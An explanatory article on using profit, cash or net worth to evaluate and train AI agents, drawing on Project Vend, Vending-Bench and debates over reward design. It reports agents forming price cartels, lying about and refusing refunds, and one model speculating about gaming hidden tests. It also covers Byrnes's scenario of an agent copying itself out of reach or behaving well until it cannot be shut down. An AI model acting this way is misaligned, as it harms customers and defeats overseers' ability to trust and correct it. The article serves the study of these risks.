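# Revenue and profit as objectives for AI agents operating in the economy

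## What revenue and profit measure, and three ways to give them to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as email, payments, web search and a place to keep notes, so it can act over many steps. Since 2025, AI companies and researchers have told such agents to run shops at a profit and have ranked them by how much money they make. Some have also trained models on sales or similar market results. These measures are attractive partly because they come from results in the world and have no maximum. But a business can also make money by lying to its customers, fixing prices with its rivals or leaving other people to pay its costs.

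In an early trial in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits from it". The agent searched the web for suppliers, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, refilled the fridge for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from metal cubes, a novelty that employees had started asking for and that the agent sold for less than it had paid.

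The agent's instructions were to make profits, but they defined bankruptcy by the cash balance, and Anthropic charted the result as "net value". These are three different quantities, and an agent can do well on one while doing badly on another.

### Four figures for one shop

Revenue is the money a business receives from sales in a period, before any costs. Profit is revenue minus the costs that the business itself bears in the same period. The cash balance is the money the business holds on a given day. Net worth is that cash plus the value of unsold stock and other assets, minus debts. Because cash and net worth describe a single moment, revenue and profit are best compared with how much cash and net worth changed over the period.

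Suppose a shop buys 100 cans of drink at $1 each, sells 80 of them at $2 each, and pays a fee of $2 a day for ten days. Its revenue is 80 × $2 = $160. Its profit is revenue minus the cost of the 80 cans it sold and the daily fees, or $160 − $80 − $20 = $60. Its cash rose by only $160 − $100 − $20 = $40, because it paid for all 100 cans. Its net worth rose by $60, which is the $40 in cash plus the 20 unsold cans at $1 each. Profit equals the change in net worth here because the owner neither put money in nor took any out, and because the unsold cans are valued at their purchase price.

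Small changes in what the shop does pull the four figures apart:

| What the shop does | Revenue | Profit | Change in cash | Change in net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 cans, sells 80 at $2 | $160 | $60 | +$40 | +$60 |
| Buys 200 cans, sells 80 at $2 | $160 | $60 | −$60 | +$60 |
| Buys 300 cans, sells them all at $0.90 | $270 | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Buys 100, sells 80 at $2, clears the last 20 at $0.50 | $170 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |
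| Buys 100 on credit, due on day twelve, sells 80 at $2 | $160 | $60 | +$140 | +$60 |

Overstocking shows up only in the cash column. The shop that bought 200 cans has 120 left, which would take another fifteen days to sell at eight a day, yet its net worth looks as healthy as before because each can still counts for $1. Something similar happened in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulation in which language models ran a vending machine with $500 of starting cash and were ranked by net worth. The two strongest models made ten runs (complete attempts at the task) between them. Only one run finished with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the one with the highest net worth. In that top-scoring run, the model kept ordering new products while older ones sat in storage, which the two researchers saw as a degree of mismanagement. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores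 the bank balance instead, but this can also mislead, because a shop that has yet to pay its supplier looks $100 richer than it is, as the last row of the table shows.

Selling below cost can raise revenue. At 90 cents a can, the shop takes in $270, far more than the $160 it began with, but loses money on every sale. Backlund and Petersson saw a milder version of this problem. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items per run, compared with 344 for a human who tried the same task once, but it priced them too low and ended with an average net worth of $582, against the human's $844. Both started with $500, so after all costs the model gained about 17 cents per item and the human gained a dollar. Ranking them by items sold would wrongly have put the model ahead.

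No column in the table includes costs that fall on people outside the business, which economists call externalities. If customers throw their empty cans in the street, the shop's profit is still $60. The books may also leave out the cost of running the model. If the can shop's agent used $70 of computing and the developer paid for it, the books would show a $60 profit even though the shop and the developer together lost $10. Andon Labs publishes a chart of each model's score against the cost of the computing used in a run.

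### The date on which the books close

The shop that cleared its last 20 cans at 50 cents made the right decision if it closes on day ten and throws out any leftover cans, because the sale brought in $10 it would otherwise never have received. If the shop stays open, the decision was a poor one, since those cans would have sold at $2 within three days. An agent scored on its bank balance on day ten is rewarded for the clearance either way. It is also penalized for restocking, since ordering another 100 cans on day nine cuts its final balance by $100 and brings in nothing before the count, even though a shop that stays open needs stock to sell on day eleven.

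Andon Labs tells each agent in Vending-Bench 2 that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year, and unrealised profits do not count. An agent should therefore run down its stock in the final weeks, because goods left in the machine add nothing to its score. Real businesses rarely have such a definite end date. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of a San Francisco shop that opened in 2026 gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Judging the shop at three months could easily give a different result from judging it at the end of the lease.

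Some evaluators deal with this by measuring profit during the run as well as at the end. *AhaBench* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience, includes a year-long vending simulation and reports more than the final profit. It gives the time-averaged profit, A = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(365)) / 365, where p(d) is the cumulative profit at the end of day d. It also gives the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a previous peak, and the rates of earning in roughly the first and last ninety days.

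Time-averaged profit and drawdown can distinguish shops whose final figures match. The can shop sells eight cans a day and earns a steady $6 a day, so after ten days its profit is $60 and its time-averaged profit is $33. Suppose a second shop sells nothing for five days and then sixteen cans a day for the next five. It also ends with $60 of profit, $40 more in cash and 20 cans on the shelf, so all four figures match. But its time-averaged profit is only $13, its drawdown is $10, and it is earning $14 a day at the end. Anyone choosing a shopkeeper for the next ten days would probably want the second one, unless the late surge was luck.

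### Instruction, score and reward

Whichever figure someone picks, there are three separate things they can do with it, and discussions of profit-seeking AI often run them together.

A profit instruction is text given to an agent that names profit as its goal. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A profit score is the profit, cash or net worth that an evaluator uses to rank agents after they have run. A profit reward is profit, sales or a close stand-in used in training to change the weights. For the can shop, the instruction would be a sentence telling the agent to make a profit over ten days, the score would be the $40 or $60 that an evaluator records for the model, and the reward would be that same number passed to a training program.

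An experiment can contain one of these without the others. Anthropic's office shop had an instruction and a chart of the outcome, but nobody trained the model on its takings. In Vending-Bench 2, a single prompt contains both the instruction and the score. The agent is told to maximise both profits and its bank balance, but only the balance is judged, so it takes priority if the two conflict. Andon Labs say they clarified the criteria so that agents would know exactly what to optimise. With a vaguer prompt, an agent may score low only because it was pursuing something else.

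Instructing an existing model to make money shows how it behaves when given that goal. If it lies to a supplier, the lie is evidence about the model and the prompt together, but it does not prove that anyone trained the model on profit. The tendency to lie might have come from ordinary text about hard-nosed business, from training on unrelated tasks, or from a belief that the situation was a game. Models given the same goal can also behave differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes several Claude models that were all trying to maximize their balance. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no deception in its runs.

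The public record does not quite show that a profit reward explains that difference. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic dropped a training component on business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, which it had used for Opus 4.7, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same account in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. Neither account describes what that training rewarded, which could have been simulated profit or a grader's opinion of how well the model negotiated. Both tie the component only to Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in much the same way.

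A profit score is limited in a different way, because it records how much an agent made but not how. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, notes that evaluators in its field rank agents mainly by accumulated economic outcome, even though a final figure reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A score does not change a model directly, but it starts to work like a reward if a developer tries several training recipes and keeps the one that does best on a vending benchmark. Backlund and Petersson worried about this when they published their own vending benchmark, because they wanted to monitor the ability to acquire capital without accidentally encouraging it.

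### Reinforcement learning, proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers usually apply a reward through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. The algorithm receives only the score, not the reasons for it. If an agent sells its eighty-first can by falsely claiming that the shop next door has closed, the extra $2 reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce arranging a good window display.

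Profit in this role is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of what they want. The owner of the can shop may want a well-run business that customers come back to, and ten days' profit is a fair guide to that as long as nobody is trying too hard to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. An agent that just keeps the shop tidy and stocked will earn more when it does its job better, but an agent that searches for every way to raise the day-ten balance will also find ways unrelated to good shopkeeping, such as leaving the supplier unpaid, as in the table.

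Other training signals are proxies too. In one common method, human judges compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. That signal measures whether an answer pleased the judge, who may not have the time or knowledge to check it. Answers that please a judge can also reduce profit. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeper agent too willing to agree to requests, and the agent gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for one. A judge reading those chats might have rated them as friendly service, but the shop lost money.

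A known-answer test, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a set of checks, compares the model's output with a fixed standard. These tests are quick and inexpensive to run, but models can game them too. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that in roughly 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model speculated about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task, including by guessing what a hidden test would catch and choosing what to submit accordingly. A known-answer test also has a maximum score, so it can't distinguish between two models that both reach it. Profit has no maximum, but in a simulation the designers' formulas determine how many cans customers buy, so profit there is still partly a measure of how well the model's choices fit a standard the designers set.

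Profit is also a noisy and slow signal. The same model with the same instructions may have a good year in one run and go bankrupt in another, whereas a correct sum gets the same mark every time. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages and produces one bank balance at the end. A training algorithm would have to determine from that balance which messages had earned the money.

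## The case for business results as a signal of competence

Profit is a slow and noisy signal, but it appeals to people who want to test or train agents for long, difficult projects, because those projects usually give a worse signal. Making fusion power practical, for example, may take decades and can succeed for the first time only once, so nobody can give an agent ten thousand attempts at it and reinforce whatever worked.

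Businesses are plentiful by comparison. They sell everything from haircuts to software, and each keeps a running account of how well it is doing. An agent that practised on them might arrive at the fusion project with skills that the project itself could never teach it. This argument has five premises:

1. Customers and suppliers provide the score, so no expert has to grade the agent's work.
2. Making a profit takes many skills at once, such as planning, negotiating and recovering from mistakes.
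3. Profit has no maximum, so it keeps separating stronger agents from weaker ones.
4. Developers can collect business results in large numbers.
5. An agent that becomes good at earning money also becomes better at other hard goals.

Someone who only wants to know whether an agent can run a shop doesn't need the last premise, and needs far fewer results than a training program would use. Anyone who hopes that competence at running shops will carry over to running reactors needs all five premises.

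### Proposals to judge agents by what they earn

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the old test gave no evidence of whether a machine could plan, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). In his version, an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and listing the product for sale. He was looking for what he calls artificial capable intelligence, which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human help. He considered this more achievable than machines that match people at everything.

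His forecast of when an AI will pass the test has changed. In 2023 he expected one to pass within two years. In December 2025, when he was running Microsoft AI, he told the podcast Moonshots (2025) that agents "don't really work yet" but would be very good within a couple of years. Two months later, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he expected models to pass before the end of 2026.

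Suleyman wanted a test, whereas *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is about training. David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience instead of from human writing. The rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from the effects of an agent's actions on the world. Their list of possible rewards includes profit and sales, along with exam results, energy consumption, crop yields and many others.

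They also mention an argument that pursuing a single such reward very effectively might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can demand many skills in a complicated world. But they do not recommend giving an agent profit as its only reward, because users could not steer an agent with one fixed reward towards their own goals. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and adapts when the user is dissatisfied. For example, the owner of the can shop from the previous section might ask for a business the neighbours like. The reward could then combine profit with return visits, and give profit less weight if the owner complained.

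Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, had a more practical reason for scoring in dollars. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality*, they complained that many percentage-based tests stop being informative well before any model reaches 100%. Once models score around 92%, errors in the test can be larger than the difference between 92 and 93. Petersson said a dollar score "never saturates because it could just make more and more money." They chose a vending machine because it was probably the simplest business an agent could run.

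### Customers as graders

Silver and Sutton object to expert graders mainly because the graders usually judge an action before seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its graders fail to appreciate. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. Experts scoring its moves one at a time might have marked down some of the best. Human opinions can still count as grounded if they report a consequence. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a person who has eaten a cake gives a better signal than an expert who has only read the recipe.

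By that standard, a sale is only partly grounded. Customers normally pay for a cake before they taste it, so a first purchase mostly shows that the cake looked good. A repeat purchase is better evidence of the taste. A buyer of vitamin pills or home insurance may go years without learning whether the product was any good. Customers are therefore best able to replace expert graders for cheap products that they buy often and can judge themselves, such as canned drinks. Someone buying a component for a fusion reactor would need to be an expert or hire one.

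### Luck and the range of skills behind a profit

An agent with no business skill could turn $100,000 into $1 million about one time in ten by gambling at fair odds. A fair bet leaves the gambler's expected wealth unchanged, so if the agent keeps betting until it has either $1 million or nothing, and succeeds with probability p, then p × $1,000,000 = $100,000 and p = 0.1. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

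Suleyman's original instructions require the AI to invent and sell a product, so it cannot pass by gambling. Those steps matter more than the sum of money. But on Moonshots, he agreed when an interviewer described the test as a tenfold return on investment, which a gambler can achieve.

The host of that interview, Peter Diamandis, thinks an AI has already shown that the feat is possible. His *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* cites Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released in 2024 to debate and post jokes on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose total market value rose above $800 million, and the agent's own holdings passed $1 million. Even if these figures are right, this was far from Suleyman's test, because Truth Terminal did not find a manufacturer or run a shop. It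 was good at attracting attention, and it did so in a speculative market that happened to be rising. Diamandis also doesn't say how many other agents promoted coins that failed.

Averaging profit over every attempt, including the failures, removes much of the effect of luck. A gambler making fair bets averages zero profit, even if he occasionally wins a lot. But a high average could still come from one narrow skill.

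Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending business, to require several skills. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The most successful models tended to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy stock at good prices. These abilities are useful, but they are weak evidence that a model can manage people or invent a product.

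A poor result can also mislead. Hackaday remarked of Suleyman's test that "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either". Many competent shopkeepers have never multiplied their money by ten, so an evaluator would learn very little from a failure.

### Does profit keep rising with ability?

A dollar score has no maximum in principle, but most businesses are not open-ended enough for that to hold in practice. If only eight people a day walk past the can shop and each wants one drink, even the best agent can't sell more than eighty cans in ten days. It could raise the price, stock something more expensive or open a second shop, but only if the evaluator allows it.

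A dollar score can also be as noisy as a percentage. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs reported a margin of more than $1,000 around each average. Telling which model ran the business better would be as hard as separating scores of 92% and 93%. The original Vending-Bench also had to be replaced, even though its score had no upper limit. When an interviewer on Latent Space suggested that it had saturated, Andon Labs' founders disagreed but conceded that its software no longer matched the way people used agents.

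Reinvestment magnifies early luck. Suppose two equally skilled agents each start with $500 and increase their money by 10% a month. If one doubles its money on the first day through a fluke, it begins $500 ahead. After a year, the gap is $500 × 1.1¹², or about $1,570. An evaluator who looked only at final balances might mistake that lead for superior ability.

Competition causes a different problem, because profit can fall as agents get better. Andon Labs found that competition led to price wars in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. Suppose a second can shop opens next door, and the two equally good agents cut their prices to $1.25. If each sells fifty cans bought for $1 apiece and pays its $20 in fees, each loses $7.50. A mediocre agent with no neighbour could still make $60. Profit therefore compares agents fairly only when they face the same market,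 and it would be a poor measure of whether agents in general were improving.

### How many businesses, and how long they take

Training depends heavily on the number of attempts. Silver and Sutton's example of successful learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more using software that checks proofs. Rejecting a bad proof took almost no resources, and the program could try again immediately.

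Real shops are a slow and expensive source of results. A thousand shops like Luna's in San Francisco, each with $100,000 and a three-year lease, would require $100 million. Even if they all ran at once, the developer would wait three years for the final results, and the model might be obsolete by then. Measuring monthly profit would be faster, but it would reward agents for whatever looks good after a month.

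Reinforcement learning also depends on trying things that may not work, and a failed shop, unlike a lost game of Go, can leave a supplier with an unpaid bill or an employee without a job. Developers who want many attempts will therefore prefer simulations, where a year of trading can pass quickly and failures harm nobody. But simulations only partly satisfy the first premise, because their customers are part of the software.

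Pushmeet Kohli, who works on AI for science at DeepMind, says in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that AI has the greatest effect where evaluation is objective, rapid and scalable, as in mathematics and chip design. Profit in a real business is fairly objective, but it isn't rapid.

Existing business records could help. A written summary of Suleyman's interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), attributes to him the view that business tasks benefit from plentiful logs and human feedback. But a sales log only shows what happened after the decisions people actually made. If a shop has always charged $2 for a drink, an agent can't learn from its records how many drinks the shop would have sold at $3.

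### Which decision earned the money

Credit assignment means tracing a run's result back to the decisions behind it. In one simple method, the training algorithm makes every decision in the run more or less likely in proportion to R − b, where R is the profit from the whole run and b is the usual profit.

Suppose the can shop usually makes $60. In one run, the agent persuades its supplier to charge 75 cents a can instead of $1, which saves $20 on 80 cans and raises the profit to $80. R − b is then $20, so the algorithm reinforces the negotiation, but it equally reinforces an idle chat with a customer about the weather. If the agent also wastes $20 on an unnecessary courier, the profit falls back to $60 and R − b is zero, so the algorithm neither reinforces the negotiation nor discourages hiring the courier.

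Over many runs these errors tend to cancel out, because chats about the weather will turn up in poor runs about as often as in good ones. But getting many runs from real businesses is expensive.

A value function can reduce the number of runs needed. This is a learned estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. After each step, the algorithm calculates

δ = r + V(after) − V(before),

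where r is the reward received at that step. In the can shop, the supplier's discount raises the expected profit from $60 to $80 before the agent has sold anything, so δ = 0 + 80 − 60 = +$20. The courier brings an immediate loss of $20 and leaves future earnings unchanged, so δ = −$20. Each decision now gets its own credit or blame, and the agent doesn't have to wait until day ten to learn from it.

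This approach, known as temporal difference learning, helped programs reach superhuman strength at backgammon. Silver and Sutton point out that developers of language models bypassed value functions by having people judge short answers. They expect researchers to return to the idea and find ways to estimate value from long streams of experience that haven't finished yet. This is still a research programme, and the problem is harder than the can shop example suggests, because the $20 there was easy to calculate from a known number of future sales. An agent running a new business would have to learn its estimates from the same scarce and noisy results that made credit assignment difficult.

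### Replies to Silver and Sutton

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make AI systems want what their designers intend, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future agents will learn through reinforcement. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects to their account of how people would control such agents.

One of his worries concerns the value function, which an agent uses to estimate the reward from each plan because the real reward arrives only after it acts. The estimate may be accurate for familiar plans and badly wrong for new ones, and new plans are what developers hope a very capable agent will produce. A bad outcome would normally correct the estimate, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself somewhere beyond its developers' control.

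The reward can also be wrong to begin with. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes imagines Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward as a system that weights a hundred measurements, including the company's profits, based on whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He admits that he may have misread their brief description. But he argues that if every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. His later post *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) adds that designers have to write reward functions in code, which makes it hard to specify what they mean.

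Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as managers change a target after they notice employees gaming it, but they do not claim that their method guarantees good behaviour. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. They disagree largely about whether people will notice a bad goal while they can still change it, and observing present-day shopkeeping agents can't settle that. Byrnes thinks current language models are a different case, because they take most of their behaviour from human writing.

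His reply leaves most of the argument about competence intact. He expects developers to build agents that "beat benchmarks and make tons of money" without solving the problem he describes. If so, rising profit could be good evidence of an agent's abilities but almost no evidence of its goals. Other readers have been more sympathetic to the proposal. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) endorses the move towards agents that learn by acting, arguing that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge can't reliably go beyond it.

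### From shops to reactors

None of these proposals includes direct evidence that skill at earning money carries over to unrelated goals. Silver and Sutton give a reason to expect broad skills from a single reward, but they report no experiment in which an agent trained on profit became better at anything else. Andon Labs makes the much smaller claim that Vending-Bench 2 measures whether models can stay coherent and manage a simulated business for a year.

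In *Moonshots EP 216*, Suleyman says he was astonished that models could learn logical reasoning from mathematics and coding puzzles and then apply it in many other fields. This is the closest the interview comes to evidence that skills transfer between fields. It suggests that training on puzzles might improve an agent's business skills, but doesn't show that training on business would improve its physics. He also expects scientific discovery to be harder for AI than his $1 million test, because it requires new knowledge, so an agent could pass the test and still be a poor scientist.

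The history of reinforcement learning gives some reason for caution. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered Go, poker and many video games but did not progress from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. DeepMind did apply machine learning to cooling Google's data centres, but as Suleyman describes it, this meant using a general method on new data rather than reusing a program trained to play Go. Modern agents may do better because they start with a language model's broad knowledge, but this still needs to be tested.

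A fair experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on business results and the other for the same amount on, for example, programming and mathematics. Both would then attempt a long project that neither had practised and that had nothing to sell, such as reproducing a difficult scientific study. The second copy is essential because almost any extra training might improve an agent's persistence or its use of tools. If the business-trained copy did no better, there would be little reason to accept the delays and expense of training on profit.

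Some business skills would probably transfer to research. An agent that has learned to check a supplier's promises might also check a laboratory's measurements. The money is also useful, since an agent working on fusion could use its earnings to hire physicists. But some habits that work in business can hurt research. A sensible shopkeeper drops a product that loses money for a year, while a research group may need to continue for ten years without results.

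The conflict is sharpest in basic research, where the benefits often go to people whom no firm can charge. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $1 to each of 50 million people. Society gains $40 million. If anyone can use the result for free once it is published, the firm that paid for it loses $10 million, and an agent trained on profit would learn not to fund such research again. Fusion research has some of the same problem. The owner of a working fusion power station could sell electricity, but much of the physics needed to build one would be just as useful to a competitor that had paid for none of the research.

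For their own scientific examples, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards tied to the scientific problem rather than profit. An agent looking for stronger materials might be rewarded for tensile strength in a simulator, and one working on global warming might be rewarded based on carbon dioxide measurements. Similarly, for part of the fusion problem, an agent could practise designing reactor walls thousands of times against a simulation of heat damage. This would give it much faster feedback than running a shop, and the feedback would be more relevant to fusion.

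## Vending-Bench: how a simulated business is run and scored

The first version of Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, gives an agent $500, an empty vending machine and an email address. The agent has to find suppliers, order drinks and snacks, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. None of these jobs is hard on its own. The founders of Andon Labs built the simulation to test whether a language model could keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time.

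### A day at the machine

Suppose the agent is starting day 12. The program sends it a list of what the machine sold the day before, along with any new emails. One is from a supplier that has shipped 100 cans of cola and expects them to arrive today.

The agent acts by calling tools to read and send email, search the web, and check its bank balance and storage inventory. Each call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, so doing research leaves less of the day for other work.

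The agent can't physically operate the machine, so it instructs a sub-agent, a second language model that plays the part of an on-site worker. The sub-agent can move cans from storage into the machine, change the prices and empty the cash box.

To order more stock, the agent writes to a wholesaler. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesaler's reply, using information about real products from a web search. If the agent then sends an order with the products, the quantities, a delivery address and its account number, the program charges the account and delivers the goods a few days later.

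When the agent has nothing more to do, it calls a tool that skips to the next morning. Overnight, the program calculates how many of each product customers bought and deducts a $2 daily fee. An agent that never buys or sells anything can pay that fee for 250 days out of its $500. Missing the payment ten days in a row bankrupts the agent and ends the run. Otherwise, the run ends after 2,000 messages.

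Long before then, the agent loses access to the record of its early work. In the standard set-up, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) of its history, or a little over 20,000 words. A supplier's address from day 3 may be gone by day 40 unless the agent has copied it into its notes.

### From a price to a number of sales

Overnight sales depend on three numbers that GPT-4o assigns to each product and that the agent does not see. The reference price is the product's normal price. Base sales are the number of units that would sell at that price on an ordinary day. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales change for each 1% that the agent charges above the reference price.

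For example, a drink might have base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, and cost the agent $1. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, the simplest version of the rule cuts sales by 1.5 × 25% = 37.5%, from 10 to 6.25 a day. Before the $2 daily fee, the agent makes $1.50 on each drink, or $9.38 a day, compared with $10 a day if it charges $2 and sells all 10.

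The same rule gives the sales and profit at any price p:

sales = 10 × (1 − 1.5 × (p − 2) / 2) = 25 − 7.5p

profit = (p − 1) × (25 − 7.5p)

Profit is zero at a price of $1, where the agent makes nothing on each drink, and again at about $3.33, where nobody buys one. Between those prices profit follows a parabola, so it peaks halfway, at about $2.17. At that price the agent sells 8.75 drinks a day and makes a daily profit of $10.21.

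The program then adjusts the sales figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather. It also applies a variety factor, which rewards a good selection of products but can cut sales by up to half if the machine offers too many. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and caps sales at the available stock.

The last step can change the best price. Suppose the drink sells 20% better on Saturdays, so customers would buy 10.5 at $2.17, but the agent has only eight in the machine. At that price, it sells all eight and makes $9.33. At $2.44, customers would buy exactly eight, and it would make $11.56. With a full machine, it could keep the price at $2.17 and make $12.25.

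An agent can estimate the elasticity by experimenting. If it charges $2 for one week and $2.50 the next, the drink's sales should fall from 70 to about 44. But a cold second week could produce a similar fall, so the agent would have to repeat the experiment to tell the two causes apart.

For this drink, that effort would earn little. Moving from $2 to the ideal price adds 21 cents a day, or $76 a year. Finding a supplier that charges 75 cents instead of $1 would raise the best possible profit to $12.51 a day, about $840 more a year. An agent that paid $2.40 a can could make at most $1.63 a day from the drink, less than the $2 daily fee.

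### The first results

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. That person had five hours, used the same tools and knew nothing in advance about the sales formula.

The two figures cover different periods, since the human reached day 67 and Sonnet kept selling until day 102 on average. But the extra days don't explain the gap, because Sonnet gained roughly $17 a day while it was still trading and the human gained about $5. A bigger problem is that net worth counts unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by the two leading models, Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, ended with more cash than it started with.

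Sonnet was also unreliable. Its worst run sold nothing and finished with $476, so the other four averaged about $2,650. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, whereas the human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. That is untested, because there was only one human run. The human did well by haggling, trying many products to see which sold, and looking up past sales statistics. Unlike Sonnet, they didn't notice that sales rose on particular days of the week.

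Most of the collapses began with a small timing mistake. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would probably have checked again that evening, but several agents never recovered from the error.

In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, which the simulation does not allow. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the program prompted it to carry on, it replied that the business was dead and no mission could continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing, although the goods had arrived after it checked for them. Haiku shortened its legal deadlines from thirty days to one second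 and demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods.

In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for goods delivered. Later, it spent about 1,300 messages typing out what it intended to do instead of using the correct format for tool calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up on the business with about half of its money left. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up too, but after hundreds of idle messages it began writing about its situation as a story, in which the agent noticed the date on an old delivery email. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

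The designers doubted that limited memory caused these failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the 30,000-token memory filled up and the day sales stopped. But that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.81. Most of the models also stopped selling after their memory had filled, as one would expect if they were forgetting important facts.

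A direct experiment gives better support for the designers' view that forgetting isn't the main problem. They ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory, which should have helped if forgetting were the main problem. But they tested only one weak model, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for the others.

Vending-Bench also varied the starting balance and the fee. Starting GPT-4o mini with $100 instead of $500 cut its sales considerably, since it had less time to place a first order before the fees used up its cash. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, and the agent often waited from one day to the next.

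### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

The second version, released in November 2025, runs for a full simulated year. It keeps the $500, the $2 fee and the bankruptcy rule, but suppliers are now a much greater hazard than a misread delivery date. Andon Labs based the new difficulties on its experience with real vending machines.

Dishonest suppliers overcharge and use bait-and-switch tactics, attracting a buyer with one offer and then supplying something worse or more expensive. Even honest suppliers try to get the highest price they can, so an agent that accepts the first quote will usually overpay. If a supplier closes, an agent that has always bought from it may have nothing to sell for a while.

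Paying a customer's refund immediately reduces the balance that decides the score. This gives an agent an obvious reason to refuse, and several have.

The change from net worth to the bank balance also affects routine work. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. The first version counted uncollected cash in net worth. Under the new rule, the agent presumably gets no credit for cash still in the machine when the year ends.

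The agents have better tools for keeping notes and setting reminders, which they need because they can't hold anywhere near a full simulated year in memory. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondhand summary, the system prompt sets a context limit of 69,000 tokens and a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If so, an agent that thinks at length before each order pays for it out of its revenue. A run averages only about 8 to 16 messages per simulated day.

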